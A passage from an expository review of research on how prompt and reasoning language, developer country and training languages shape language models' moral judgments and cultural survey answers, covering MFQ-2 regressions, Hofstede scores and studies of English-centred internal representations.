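Some of the input effect may come from the translations themselves. The researchers asked for colloquial Chinese, with cultural adaptation where appropriate. In one Reddit post, the narrator's sister-in-law lives at home and her mother still pays many of her bills. In the Chinese version she is around sixty and "lies flat", slang for giving up on effort, which makes her look worse. The reasoning effect doesn't have this problem, because that comparison keeps the story the same. With Google Translate, the effects were similar, at 7.8 points for reasoning and 3.4 for input, but the overall drop in blame from all-English to all-Chinese shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

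### Which moral concerns shifted

To find out what changed in the judgments, Li and colleagues had five language models score how far each narrator was guided by the six foundations of the MFQ-2. They then fitted a regression for each model and condition:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the model blames the narrator, each *s* is a story's score on one foundation, and each *w* is the weight of that foundation in the model's verdicts. The baseline *b* measures how severe the model is when no foundation is prominent. These are the average changes from the all-English condition when one language switches to Chinese:

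| Part of the regression | Reddit, input | Reddit, reasoning | Chinese set, input | Chinese set, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline severity | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Care | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Equality | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Proportionality | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Loyalty | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Family authority | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Institutional authority | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
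| Purity | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The reasoning language mainly affected baseline severity, but it also affected the weight of care in the Reddit dilemmas. A fall of 0.36 in baseline severity would lower a 40% chance of blame to about 32%. The input language had more effect than the reasoning language on the weights of purity and institutional authority in both sets of dilemmas, and on the weight of loyalty in the Chinese set. The purity result is doubtful because the five scoring models often disagreed about purity, as did the two people who checked a sample. The study gives no margins of error for these changes.

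The foundations' order of importance stayed nearly the same across conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep their priorities in Chinese and apply them more leniently. This fits the finding in *One Model, Many Morals* that verdicts vary more across six languages than the reasoning behind them does.

A few of their examples seem to show more than a difference in leniency. In one, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every thread about a controversial public figure. The English answer calls this censorship, while the Chinese answer excuses it on the grounds that China expects platforms to keep cyberspace "clean". The researchers cite such cases as evidence that the reasoning language brings in a different moral framework. However, they chose these cases for their large shifts. The language of the dilemma also changed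 along with the language of the reasoning, so the examples can't show which one was responsible.

### Two kinds of authority

The table has two rows for authority because the MFQ-2's single category grouped a son defying his father with an employee defying a manager. Reddit's conflicts over authority were mostly about parents, siblings and in-laws, while those in the Chinese set were mostly about workplaces, civic rules and professional duties. Li and colleagues therefore split authority in two, following the Confucian distinction between *xiào*, duty to one's family, and *zhōng*, loyalty to institutions.

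The Western category was too broad for comparing these two sets of dilemmas. In the Chinese set, the weight of family authority changed slightly more with the reasoning language, while the weight of institutional authority changed more with the input language, a difference that a combined score would have hidden.

The split improved the regression's predictions very little, though. The chance that it ranks a blamed narrator above an unblamed one rose from 76.4% to 76.8% in English and from 77.8% to 78.2% in Chinese. The difference in topics that revealed the problem also doesn't show that Chinese people separate the two kinds of authority more than Americans do. Researchers could test that with a questionnaire, by asking people in both countries about parents and employers separately and checking how closely the answers correlate. The MFQ-2 divided fairness for a similar reason.

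### More lenient than either human standard

The 13 models' average rate of blame was 39.6% for the Reddit dilemmas, compared with 53.6% for the Reddit community. For the Chinese dilemmas it was 29.7%, compared with 50% in the human answers. Twelve models were below the human rate on the Reddit dilemmas and all 13 were below it on the Chinese dilemmas, so the models reproduced neither community's standard.

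Reasoning in Chinese didn't bring them closer to the Chinese one. If it had, the rate of blame on the Chinese dilemmas should have risen towards 50%, but the published rates average about 33% in the all-English condition and 29% in the all-Chinese one.

Neither of the figures for human judgments represents a whole country. Only about 48% of Reddit's web traffic comes from the United States, and the people who comment on strangers' quarrels are a self-selected group. The Chinese figure comes from an answer key, and a result of exactly 50% probably reflects how the dataset was built more than how harshly Chinese people judge. Still, a model that matched the key would have blamed half of the narrators.

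The models may have been lenient because the stories are in the first person. A narrator explains his own motives, and post-training rewards assistants for being agreeable. This could especially affect the Chinese set, which was rewritten from third-person accounts of moral failings. The platform administrator, for example, explains that he was trying to avoid heated arguments. Giving the models the original versions would show how much the rewriting matters.

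### What the instruction changes

To make a model reason in Chinese, the researchers told it that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese. This instruction is close to cultural prompting, so a model might adopt a Chinese persona as well as switch languages.

Ernie's results suggest that the instruction itself affects its judgments. On the Chinese dilemmas, Ernie never reasoned in English when instructed to. It blamed 43.6% of narrators when the prompt called it a native English speaker and 31.5% when the prompt called it a native Chinese speaker. Its reasoning was apparently in Chinese both times, so the reasoning language can't explain the difference.

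Li and colleagues tried to remove the persona by asking three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. Across 30 stories, the share of verdicts that differed from those under the English prompt fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. The drops for Qwen and Claude are probably one story each, so the test is too small to show whether a persona is involved.

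*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used the same design, but the prompt required all analysis to be in English or Japanese without mentioning native speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a fictional country that was already winning a conflict and could destroy its defenceless rival with nuclear weapons. Claude launched in 93% of runs when everything was in English and in 7% when everything was in Japanese. It launched in 37% of runs with an English prompt and Japanese reasoning, and in 80% with a Japanese prompt and English reasoning. By the formula above, the reasoning effect is 64.5 percentage points and the input effect is 21.5.

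So the reasoning language can have the larger effect without an explicit persona, at least in one model and one unusual scenario. In the main experiment, which did not specify the reasoning language, French prompts reduced Claude's launches in this scenario as much as Japanese ones did, from 40% to zero. This weakens the obvious explanation that the effect comes from Japan's memory of Hiroshima.

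A model might also reach a verdict in its hidden states and then write reasons to fit. Li and colleagues compared English and Chinese reasoning about the same story. The verdicts differed in 19% of all pairs and in 14% of the quarter with the most similar reasoning. The rate fell to 3% when the final explanations were also very similar, but that is weak evidence, because opposite verdicts seldom come with similar explanations.

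Making a model reason in a particular language can also make it reason worse. Lee and colleagues found that requiring small models to reason in the user's language, without extra training, lowered their scores on moral dilemmas by about 2 points on average. When a model's verdicts change with the language of its reasoning, some of the changes may therefore be ordinary mistakes.

### The foreign-language effect in people

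People's moral judgments can also change with the language of a dilemma. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Costa, Foucart and colleagues asked 725 students whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five others. In their native language, 18% said yes, compared with 44% in a foreign one. Native English speakers said yes more often in Spanish, and native Spanish speakers said yes more often in English, so the cause was the language being foreign rather than the culture associated with either language.

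The closest parallel to the models' leniency is in *How foreign language shapes moral judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015), where people using a foreign language were more forgiving of acts such as telling a white lie to get a cheaper fare. The researchers suggest that social and moral norms come to mind less strongly in a foreign language. In a second paper, *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015), they found that using a foreign language also dulls emotion, but that this didn't explain the change in judgments.

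The moral foreign language effect in humans is too unreliable to explain much about models. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results and found a small average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. For everyday moral stories, the type most like Reddit's, the effect was 0.12 and not distinguishable from zero. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024), a review of 57 experiments, found that the effect is also inconsistent in people who know the second language very well. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in students who had spoken Catalan and Spanish from an early age.

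Early bilinguals are probably the better comparison for a model that is fluent in both languages. In *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals*, Wong and Ng (2018) found that language affected the moral judgements of 86 early speakers of English and Chinese, and that the effect depended on which language was dominant. If models worked the same way, those trained mainly on Chinese should be more lenient in English. But all four Chinese-made models with complete data blamed fewer narrators in the Chinese dilemmas when they reasoned in Chinese than in English. That counts against the parallel, unless these models also learned mostly from English.

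The results from the nuclear scenario don't match the findings in people either. Using a foreign language made people more willing to kill for a good outcome, but using Japanese made Claude less willing. Claude's Japanese reasoning also contained moral vocabulary more often than its English reasoning.

### Asking for advice in six languages

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, by Shourya Jain and Paras Chopra, examined longer answers. They wrote 20 questions asking for advice on topics such as health, business and education, with no reference to any culture. Five small and medium-sized models answered each question ten times in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. A second model could usually match the answers to the culture of their original language, even after translation into English.

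This shows that models draw on local context even when a question doesn't ask for it. It is weaker evidence about their values, since an answer can mention Indian schools and rupees but still give advice that reflects American priorities. Translation may also leave traces in the wording that help the judge guess the original language. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew also consistently received lower scores for the quality of their advice than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

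Other studies disagree about how much cultural knowledge a change of language brings out. *x1* (2026) found that models trained to think in the language associated with a culture recalled fewer facts about it, but more accurate ones. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, switching prompts between English and Chinese didn't reliably produce the thinking styles that psychologists associate with each culture. That study varied only the language of the prompt, which didn't affect responses to the moral dilemmas in a consistent direction.

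Jain and Chopra changed the language of the question and the answer together, so their design has the same limitation as an ordinary test of moral dilemmas. Researchers could ask for advice in English, have the model reason in Hindi, and request the final answer in English. If the advice still had an Indian context, that would show that the reasoning language is enough to produce it. Indian and American readers could then judge whose priorities the advice reflects, since a model that only labels cultures can't settle that.

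## Value surveys answered by American and Chinese models

Chinese language models answer surveys about morality more like Americans than like Chinese people, even though China's government requires companies to build socialist values into them. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this in a comparison of ten Chinese and ten American models. Other researchers have found a similar lean with different questionnaires. It often shrinks when the questions are in Chinese, but it rarely disappears. The distance between any one model's answers and those of people in either country is much less certain, because even reversing the order of the answer options can change what a model answers.

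Giving value surveys to models became popular with *Which Humans?* (2023), in which Mohammad Atari, Mona Xue and colleagues gave GPT models the World Values Survey. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people. Almost all the early evidence came from American models, so it couldn't show whether the developer's country was responsible for this pattern.

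### Ten models from each country

The Chinese models in the Haslett study included DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and the American ones included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered the 36 items of the MFQ-2 and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. The researchers compared their answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents to the MFQ-2, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to the World Values Survey. Each model answered as a Chinese person, as an American and with no nationality, 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese in each case.

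Some people give high ratings to everything. To correct for this, the researchers rescaled each person's and each model's answers to have the same average and spread, then computed the cosine similarity between each model and each person. After this rescaling, cosine similarity is the same as ordinary correlation, so someone who rates three acts 1, 2 and 3 has a similarity of 1 with someone who rates them 4, 6 and 8. The measure reflects which acts a person finds worse than others, but not how strict that person is overall.

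On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. The gap was slightly smaller for Chinese models (about 0.29) than for American ones (about 0.32). On the MFQ-2, the gap was about 0.18, with no detectable difference between models from the two countries. Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, refused to answer at least one World Values Survey question in all 20 attempts, so the main result for that survey covers only 15 models.

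The MFQ-2 gap probably overstates the difference in values. The average of the Chinese respondents' own answers was slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's answers. This can happen if Chinese respondents differ more from one another or answer less carefully, which lowers correlations, as it may have done in the Korean study. All 20 models still showed a larger gap than the Chinese average did, so noise doesn't explain all of it. The World Values Survey data don't have this problem.

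To find out which questions caused the gap, the researchers removed one moral concern at a time. Without the items on care, the MFQ-2 gap shrank by about a third. Americans and models both rated care highest, while Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings. This fits Buchtel and colleagues' finding that, for their Chinese participants, the word "immoral" had little to do with harm. Removing loyalty or authority widened the gap, so it doesn't seem to come from the models undervaluing those two.

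On the World Values Survey, models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese people were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits one isn't entitled to. Removing the question on homosexuality, which had the largest effect of any question, shrank the gap by only a tenth. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American models.

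Haslett and colleagues conclude that Chinese prompts and a Chinese persona only slightly reduced the models' lean toward Americans. Their published coefficients suggest a somewhat larger effect on the World Values Survey. Using a group's language raised the models' similarity to that group by 0.042 on average, and assigning its nationality raised it by 0.038. Switching from an English prompt with an American persona to a Chinese prompt with a Chinese persona would therefore raise a model's similarity to Chinese people by about 0.08 and lower its similarity to Americans by about the same amount. The gap between the two similarities would narrow from roughly 0.36 to 0.20. On the MFQ-2, it would narrow from roughly 0.21 to 0.14.

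### DeepSeek and GPT on Hofstede's survey

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures. Its 24 questions produce scores on six dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, competitiveness (which Hofstede called masculinity), avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation, and indulgence. For example, the score for individualism is

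individualism = 35(*m*₄ − *m*₁) + 35(*m*₉ − *m*₆) + *C*

Here each *m* is the average answer to a question about an ideal job, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of little or no importance), and *C* is a constant. Question 1 asks about time for personal life, question 6 about interesting work, question 4 about job security, and question 9 about having a job that family and friends respect. A population that cares more about personal time and interesting work than about security and respect gets a high score.

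Luther and Brown measured how far a model was from a country by adding up the differences on all six dimensions. On Hofstede's published scores, the United States and China are 236 points apart. The researchers call a distance of up to 90 a strong alignment and one of 90 to 120 a soft alignment. Each model completed the survey 20 times under each condition. The table gives its distance from the United States, then its distance from China:

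| Model | English | Chinese | English, Chinese persona | Chinese, Chinese persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 / 299 | 120 / 234 | 139 / 177 | 63 / 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76 / 245 | 145 / 196 | 155 / 171 | 102 / 222 |
| GPT-5 | 77 / 223 | 99 / 213 | 268 / 164 | 182 / 149 |
| GPT-4o | 87 / 216 | 137 / 186 | 130 / 115 | 137 / 122 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 / 240 | 183 / 89 | 179 / 161 | 176 / 93 |
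| GPT-4 | 192 / 128 | 185 / 228 | 165 / 161 | 168 / 230 |

Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under every condition, and DeepSeek-V3 was closest when it answered in Chinese as a Chinese person. GPT-4.1 showed strong alignment with China when it answered in Chinese, and GPT-4o showed soft alignment with China when it answered in English as a Chinese person.

Luther and Brown group GPT-5 with the DeepSeek models because it never came within 120 points of China. But when given a Chinese persona, it was closer to China than to the United States in both languages. In English it overshot China's scores of 20 on individualism and 24 on indulgence, scoring −6 and −9. GPT-5 can therefore move far from American answers, but in this case it exaggerated the Chinese ones.

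GPT-4's answers were closer to China's in English and closer to those of the United States in Chinese, the opposite of what one would expect. The English result may not be due to chance, since *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites another study in which GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's survey matched Chinese values better than American ones.

The distances depend partly on the constants in the formulas. Luther and Brown chose these so that the models' scores would fall roughly between 0 and 100, and a different selection of models would have led to different constants. If the constant for individualism were 20 points lower, GPT-4o's English answers would be 107 points from the United States instead of 87, and 196 from China instead of 216. The change in a model's score between languages is more reliable, because the constant is the same in both.

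### More interdependent and holistic in Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about language. They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 a series of psychological tests in English and Chinese, collecting 100 responses per language for each test. In Chinese, both models were more interdependent, putting more weight on relationships and the group, and more holistic, paying more attention to context and less to formal logic.

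*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes the tests. In one, models chose pairs of circles to represent a person's relationships with family or colleagues, and the circles overlapped more when the models worked in Chinese. In another, they judged an argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the models were more likely to reject it in Chinese. In Chinese, they also attributed people's behaviour more to the situation and less to personality.

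The language of the prompt also affected practical advice. When asked in Chinese to choose an insurance slogan, GPT was more likely to recommend one about the customer's family than one about their own peace of mind. When the researchers told the models in English to answer as an average person born and living in China, the answers became more like those given in Chinese.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that Lu and colleagues tested only two models, used as few as four items in some tests and didn't release their materials. Sun and Wang ran four experiments on four American and four Chinese models, including the newer GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5. They had to write new items, and used 30 to 60 in each experiment. The journal that published the original study declined to publish their reply.

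The language of the prompt made almost no difference to the average across all eight models. When the models predicted how relationships would develop, their average ratings on a seven-point scale differed by 0.004 points between the languages. Some individual models changed more, and in opposite directions. GPT-4.1's ratings were 0.23 points higher in Chinese, and Kimi K2's were 0.30 points lower. When the models explained people's behaviour, Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, while those of GPT-4.1 and ERNIE were about 0.18 points lower. No model showed a consistent cultural tendency across all four experiments. In an extra test with the overlapping circles, only ERNIE answered differently in the two languages.

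However, several features of these experiments would have made a cultural difference hard to find. Under the sample instructions, models should assume nothing about cultural background and give a neutral rating if the scenario lacks detail. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, and Lu and colleagues had already found that such a persona makes English answers resemble Chinese ones. In the experiment meant to replace the original tests of interdependence, models judged how likely situations were to improve. This is quite different from rating statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", an example from the original study quoted in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*.

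The reply is therefore good evidence that the tendencies depend on the task and the instructions, but weak evidence that Lu and colleagues' results were wrong. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* also found mixed results with GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5. In Chinese, the two models together put slightly more weight on group causes of a worker's lateness (3.05 against 2.93 on a seven-point scale). But ERNIE was more likely in English than in Chinese to pair words by relationship, such as a seagull with the sky, a habit psychologists associate with East Asia.

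### Moving towards China and staying closer to the United States

Lu and colleagues compared each model's answers in one language with its answers in the other, while Haslett and colleagues compared models' answers with people's. A model's answers can shift towards Chinese people's answers when it responds in Chinese and still be closer to Americans'.

Suppose Americans average 3.0 on a seven-point scale of interdependence, Chinese people average 5.0, and a model averages 3.2 in English and 3.7 in Chinese. The model scores closer to the Chinese average when it answers in Chinese, but that score is still closer to the American average (0.7 points away) than to the Chinese average (1.3 points away).

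The shift could also count as large by the measure psychologists usually use, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, its shift of 0.5 points is one standard deviation, a large effect, but the same shift is only half a standard deviation if people's answers have one of 1.0. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models' answers vary much less than people's, so an effect that is large for a model may cover only a small part of the distance between two countries.

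GPT-4o's answers to Hofstede's survey shifted in a similar way. When the language changed from English to Chinese, its scores moved 50 points further from those of the United States and 30 points closer to China's, but they were still closer to the United States (137 points away) than to China (186). Its scores for acceptance of unequal power and long-term orientation moved towards China's, but its individualism score rose from 61 to 94, away from China's 20. Individualism fell in four of the six models when they switched to Chinese, as Lu and colleagues would predict, and rose in the other two.

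*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight models in which those trained in the United States were less collectivist than those trained in China. Even with this difference, the Chinese models could still answer more like Americans than like Chinese people.

Some Chinese models may be real exceptions, though. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Qwen's responses to debate statements matched Hofstede's description of China on every dimension, while those of DeepSeek, also a Chinese model, did not.

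### Whether questionnaires measure anything stable

A person who strongly agrees with a statement will usually still agree if the answer options are reversed, but models are less consistent. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation of the differences between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

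Adding a neutral option can completely change the result of a value survey. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 countries and got a ranking when the model had to choose one country from each pair. When the model could also answer that it had no preference, it did so for every pair.

Khan and colleagues also tested cultural prompting on surveys. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) had tested this method on OpenAI's models. Naming a country brought the later models closer to its people's answers for 71% to 81% of countries, but didn't help or made the match worse for the rest. In Khan and colleagues' test, models answering as people from 15 countries were on average about six times as far from the human answers as the countries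 were from each other. With prompts that a program had optimised, they were still about twice as far.

Those ratios probably exaggerate the failure. A country's average answer to a question is usually somewhere in the middle of the scale, so national averages tend to be close together. A model at its most predictable setting gives one definite answer, and an individual Pakistani's or Brazilian's answer would often be far from every national average too.

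Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of the variation in models' answers is noise. They gave 12 models the ten questions that Tao and colleagues had used to place models on a map of the world's cultures. For each model and question, they computed

noise ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

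The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions. Changing only the tone of the prompt, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model 2.4 units on the map, which is about the distance between some countries on it.

This ratio shows how well a survey can tell one model from another, not whether models resemble Americans. Suppose Americans average 6.5 on a ten-point question, Chinese people average 2.5, and a group of models all average between 7 and 8. If the models differ from each other by 0.4 points on average and rewording the question moves each one by 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, so nobody could reliably rank the models, but every model would still be much closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

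Nguyen and Ahmad's results fit this pattern. All ten models they could place on the map were on the side that favours self-expression over physical and economic security, where most Western countries are. The Chinese model Yi-6B was almost exactly where Tao and colleagues had found the average OpenAI model. However, two small Qwen models were above the top edge of the plotted map, so a model can lean towards the West without resembling a Western population.

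Refusals are another source of error. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place Llama-3.1-8B because it wouldn't answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, or AceGPT, a model designed for Arabic, because it wouldn't answer one about national pride. Haslett and colleagues found some of the clearest differences between Chinese people and Americans in their views on sexual morality. If models refuse such questions, the remaining questions may make countries look more alike than they are. Giving models a persona can make them refuse less often, but their answers then reflect the persona.

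The general lean towards American answers is more reliable than any particular distance, because random noise wouldn't push models from both countries in the same direction on several questionnaires. A shared habit, such as always giving the answer that sounds kindest, could, and it might not reflect how the models behave outside a survey.

### Why Chinese models might lean American

The most common explanation is that Chinese and American developers train on much of the same, mostly English web text. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial because the companies don't publish their training data. AceGPT could have partly tested the explanation, but it didn't answer enough questions. Language alone is probably not the whole explanation. Nguyen and Ahmad cite work in which even models trained only on Arabic favoured Western cultural content, which suggests that text in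 a language doesn't always reflect the culture of its speakers.

Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. Haslett and colleagues mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek did this, and reports that DeepSeek's model identified itself as GPT-4. Neither shows that moral values were passed on. Even if they were, distillation would explain how the lean spread to Chinese models but not why American models had it. Researchers could test whether distillation passes on values by training one copy of a small model on an American model's answers and another copy on a Chinese model's, then giving both copies the surveys.

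Similar post-training could produce the lean even in models with different training text. Developers in both countries train assistants to be helpful and harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the MFQ-2 calls care. That would explain why care accounts for a large and equal share of the MFQ-2 gap in Chinese and American models. Post-training is a less obvious explanation for the answers about casual sex or benefits. Post-trained models can also give very uniform answers. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, ERNIE gave the highest possible rating in all 100 runs when asked in English how often it would ideally feel calm, pleasant emotions.

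The most direct evidence about post-training comes from politics. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven open models before and after post-training. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven models showed little preference. Afterwards, all three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable.

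Qwen 2.5 changed most during post-training, from nearly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It was the only one of the seven models to end up clearly favouring China, and seven is too few to establish a general rule. Still, the result shows that post-training can give a model a strong national preference that wasn't visible before. The model may already have had a preference that the forced choice didn't reveal.

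The developer's country can strongly affect a model's answers about China's conduct but have little effect on its answers about divorce or care. One possible reason is that Chinese developers pay close attention to politically sensitive answers and otherwise use much the same methods as American companies. The surveys can't confirm this, because Haslett and colleagues tested only finished assistants. Researchers could check by giving the MFQ-2 and the World Values Survey to Chinese models before and after post-training. If the American lean was present beforehand, training text or distillation would be the more likely cause, but if it appeared only afterwards, as Qwen's preference for China did, the cause would be post-training.

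## What changes when the training languages change

Chinese models may answer value surveys like Americans because of their training text. Comparing finished models can't settle this, since they also differ in size, design, post-training and random variation from training. Small models that differ only in their training languages make a better test. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models for this purpose in *Double Trouble* and found that learning a second language slightly changes how a model represents English. But words for physical things changed at least as much as words for values or family life, so the change isn't specifically cultural.

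### Adding a language to English

Each model has 310 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The bilingual models learned English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. They trained on text such as children's books, conversations between children and carers, and film subtitles. Each bilingual model processed about 50 million tokens in each language.

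The researchers then tested the models in English. They wrote 50 pairs of opposites, such as red and white, honour and shame, or duty and freedom, and measured where each of 1,000 English concepts falls between the two. A wedding dress, for example, might be closer to white in one model and closer to red in another. For each pair of opposites, the disagreement between two models is

*D* = average over all concepts of |position in model A − position in model B|

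Two models with identical English training also disagree, because each starts from different random numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this chance variation with pairs of English-only models and subtracted it:

effect = *D*(English-only, bilingual) − *D*(English-only, another English-only)

A bilingual model can't match an English-only model in both the amount of English and the total amount of training, so the researchers matched each in turn. They also repeated both comparisons with different English documents for the two models.

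| Matched between the models | English documents | Chance disagreement | Median effect of a second language | Effect as a share of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | Different | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training | Same | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | Different | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

The effect was above zero for all eight languages when the two models were trained on the same English documents. Two things limit how convincing this is. The researchers trained each bilingual model only once, and the eight comparisons seem to use the same English-only model. If that model were unusual, every bilingual model would look too different from it. Longer training also increases disagreement by itself, from 2.26 to 3.20 between English-only models. In the first two rows, the bilingual model trained for twice as long as the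 model it was compared with, so some of the effect may come from the extra training.

As a control, the researchers tested 100 everyday physical words, including body parts. These words changed more than the 1,000 main concepts, with an average effect of 0.483 compared with 0.386. They should have changed less if a second language mainly brought in cultural associations. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore describe a general change in representation, and warn against treating it as a property of a language, its speakers or their cultures. Physical words aren't perfectly neutral, though, because languages divide the body differently. Russian *ruka*, for example, can mean hand or arm.

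The study has no separate result for emotions or moral judgments. Values and norms were one of ten categories of concepts, and the categories that contributed most to the effect were food, symbols and colours, and social identity.

The main experiment measures how Persian changes a model's English, but the greater concern is that English changes its Persian. For each of the eight second languages, the researchers also compared bilingual models with models trained only on that language, and found differences in all of them. But they report how much models vary between random starts only for English, so it is unclear whether English changed a model's Persian more than a new random start would have.

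### A shared space closest to English

The effect of a second language was largest in the middle layers, where models also seem to represent several languages in a common way. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of this common representation from Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

A model normally converts its hidden state into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. Wendler and colleagues made this conversion after every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. When they asked Llama-2 to translate French *fleur* into Chinese, the middle layers produced the English word "flower", and the correct Chinese character appeared only in the layers near the end.

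"Do Llamas Work in English?" proposes that Llama-2's middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages. It doesn't conclude that the model translates everything into English first, but it suggests that an English bias in this space could affect a model's emotional stance. The paper's example of "flower" can't show whether this happens, because *fleur* and its Chinese equivalent mean much the same thing. A word such as *frustrado* would be a better test. In Qwen and Ministral, it is grouped with different feelings than "frustrated" is, so a shared space can preserve at least some differences between languages.

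*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extended the finding from single words to whole sentences by checking whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, whose training covered 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while grammatical words such as "the" seldom did in Llama and Aya.

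Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Directions made from English sentences worked better than directions made from sentences in the output language, such as French or Mandarin. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens that the concepts are English, because steering changes what the model writes, but it isn't proof. A model trained mostly on English may have less noisy representations of English sentences.

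Later work suggests the shared space doesn't depend on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They broke the models' internal computations into features and scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (active equally often in all five).

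In the 12-layer models, the scores rose in the middle layers and fell towards the end, regardless of how much of the training data was English. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Harrasse and colleagues also found a feature that connected Arabic *qalb*, "heart", with an older sense of "change". This single example suggests that a model can represent a relation specific to one language alongside features shared by all its languages.

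In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) question the logit lens by applying two kinds of test to the same hidden states. One converts a hidden state into words and identifies their language. The other compares it with the regions where hidden states for each language usually fall. In Llama-3.1, the first test still showed a strong English bias in layers where the second already favoured the prompt's language. The two tests often disagreed in other models too, and there is no independent way to tell which is right.

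The English bias also depends on the model. When Bayazit and colleagues had models translate between two languages other than English, English words were fairly probable inside Llama-2, less probable in Aya-23, and least probable in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Post-training made little difference, which weakens the idea that it gives assistants American values by making their internal processing more English. Post-training could still change their values in other ways.

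The mix of training languages may matter from the beginning. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) tracks the shared space through training and finds that it forms early and then stays fairly stable. How well a language fits into it depends on how similar the language is to the others and on the composition of the data. So an English-heavy model's space probably does lean towards English, but more balanced training can reduce this. None of these studies compares how emotions or moral concepts are arranged in that space with human ratings.

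### Better language skills without local values

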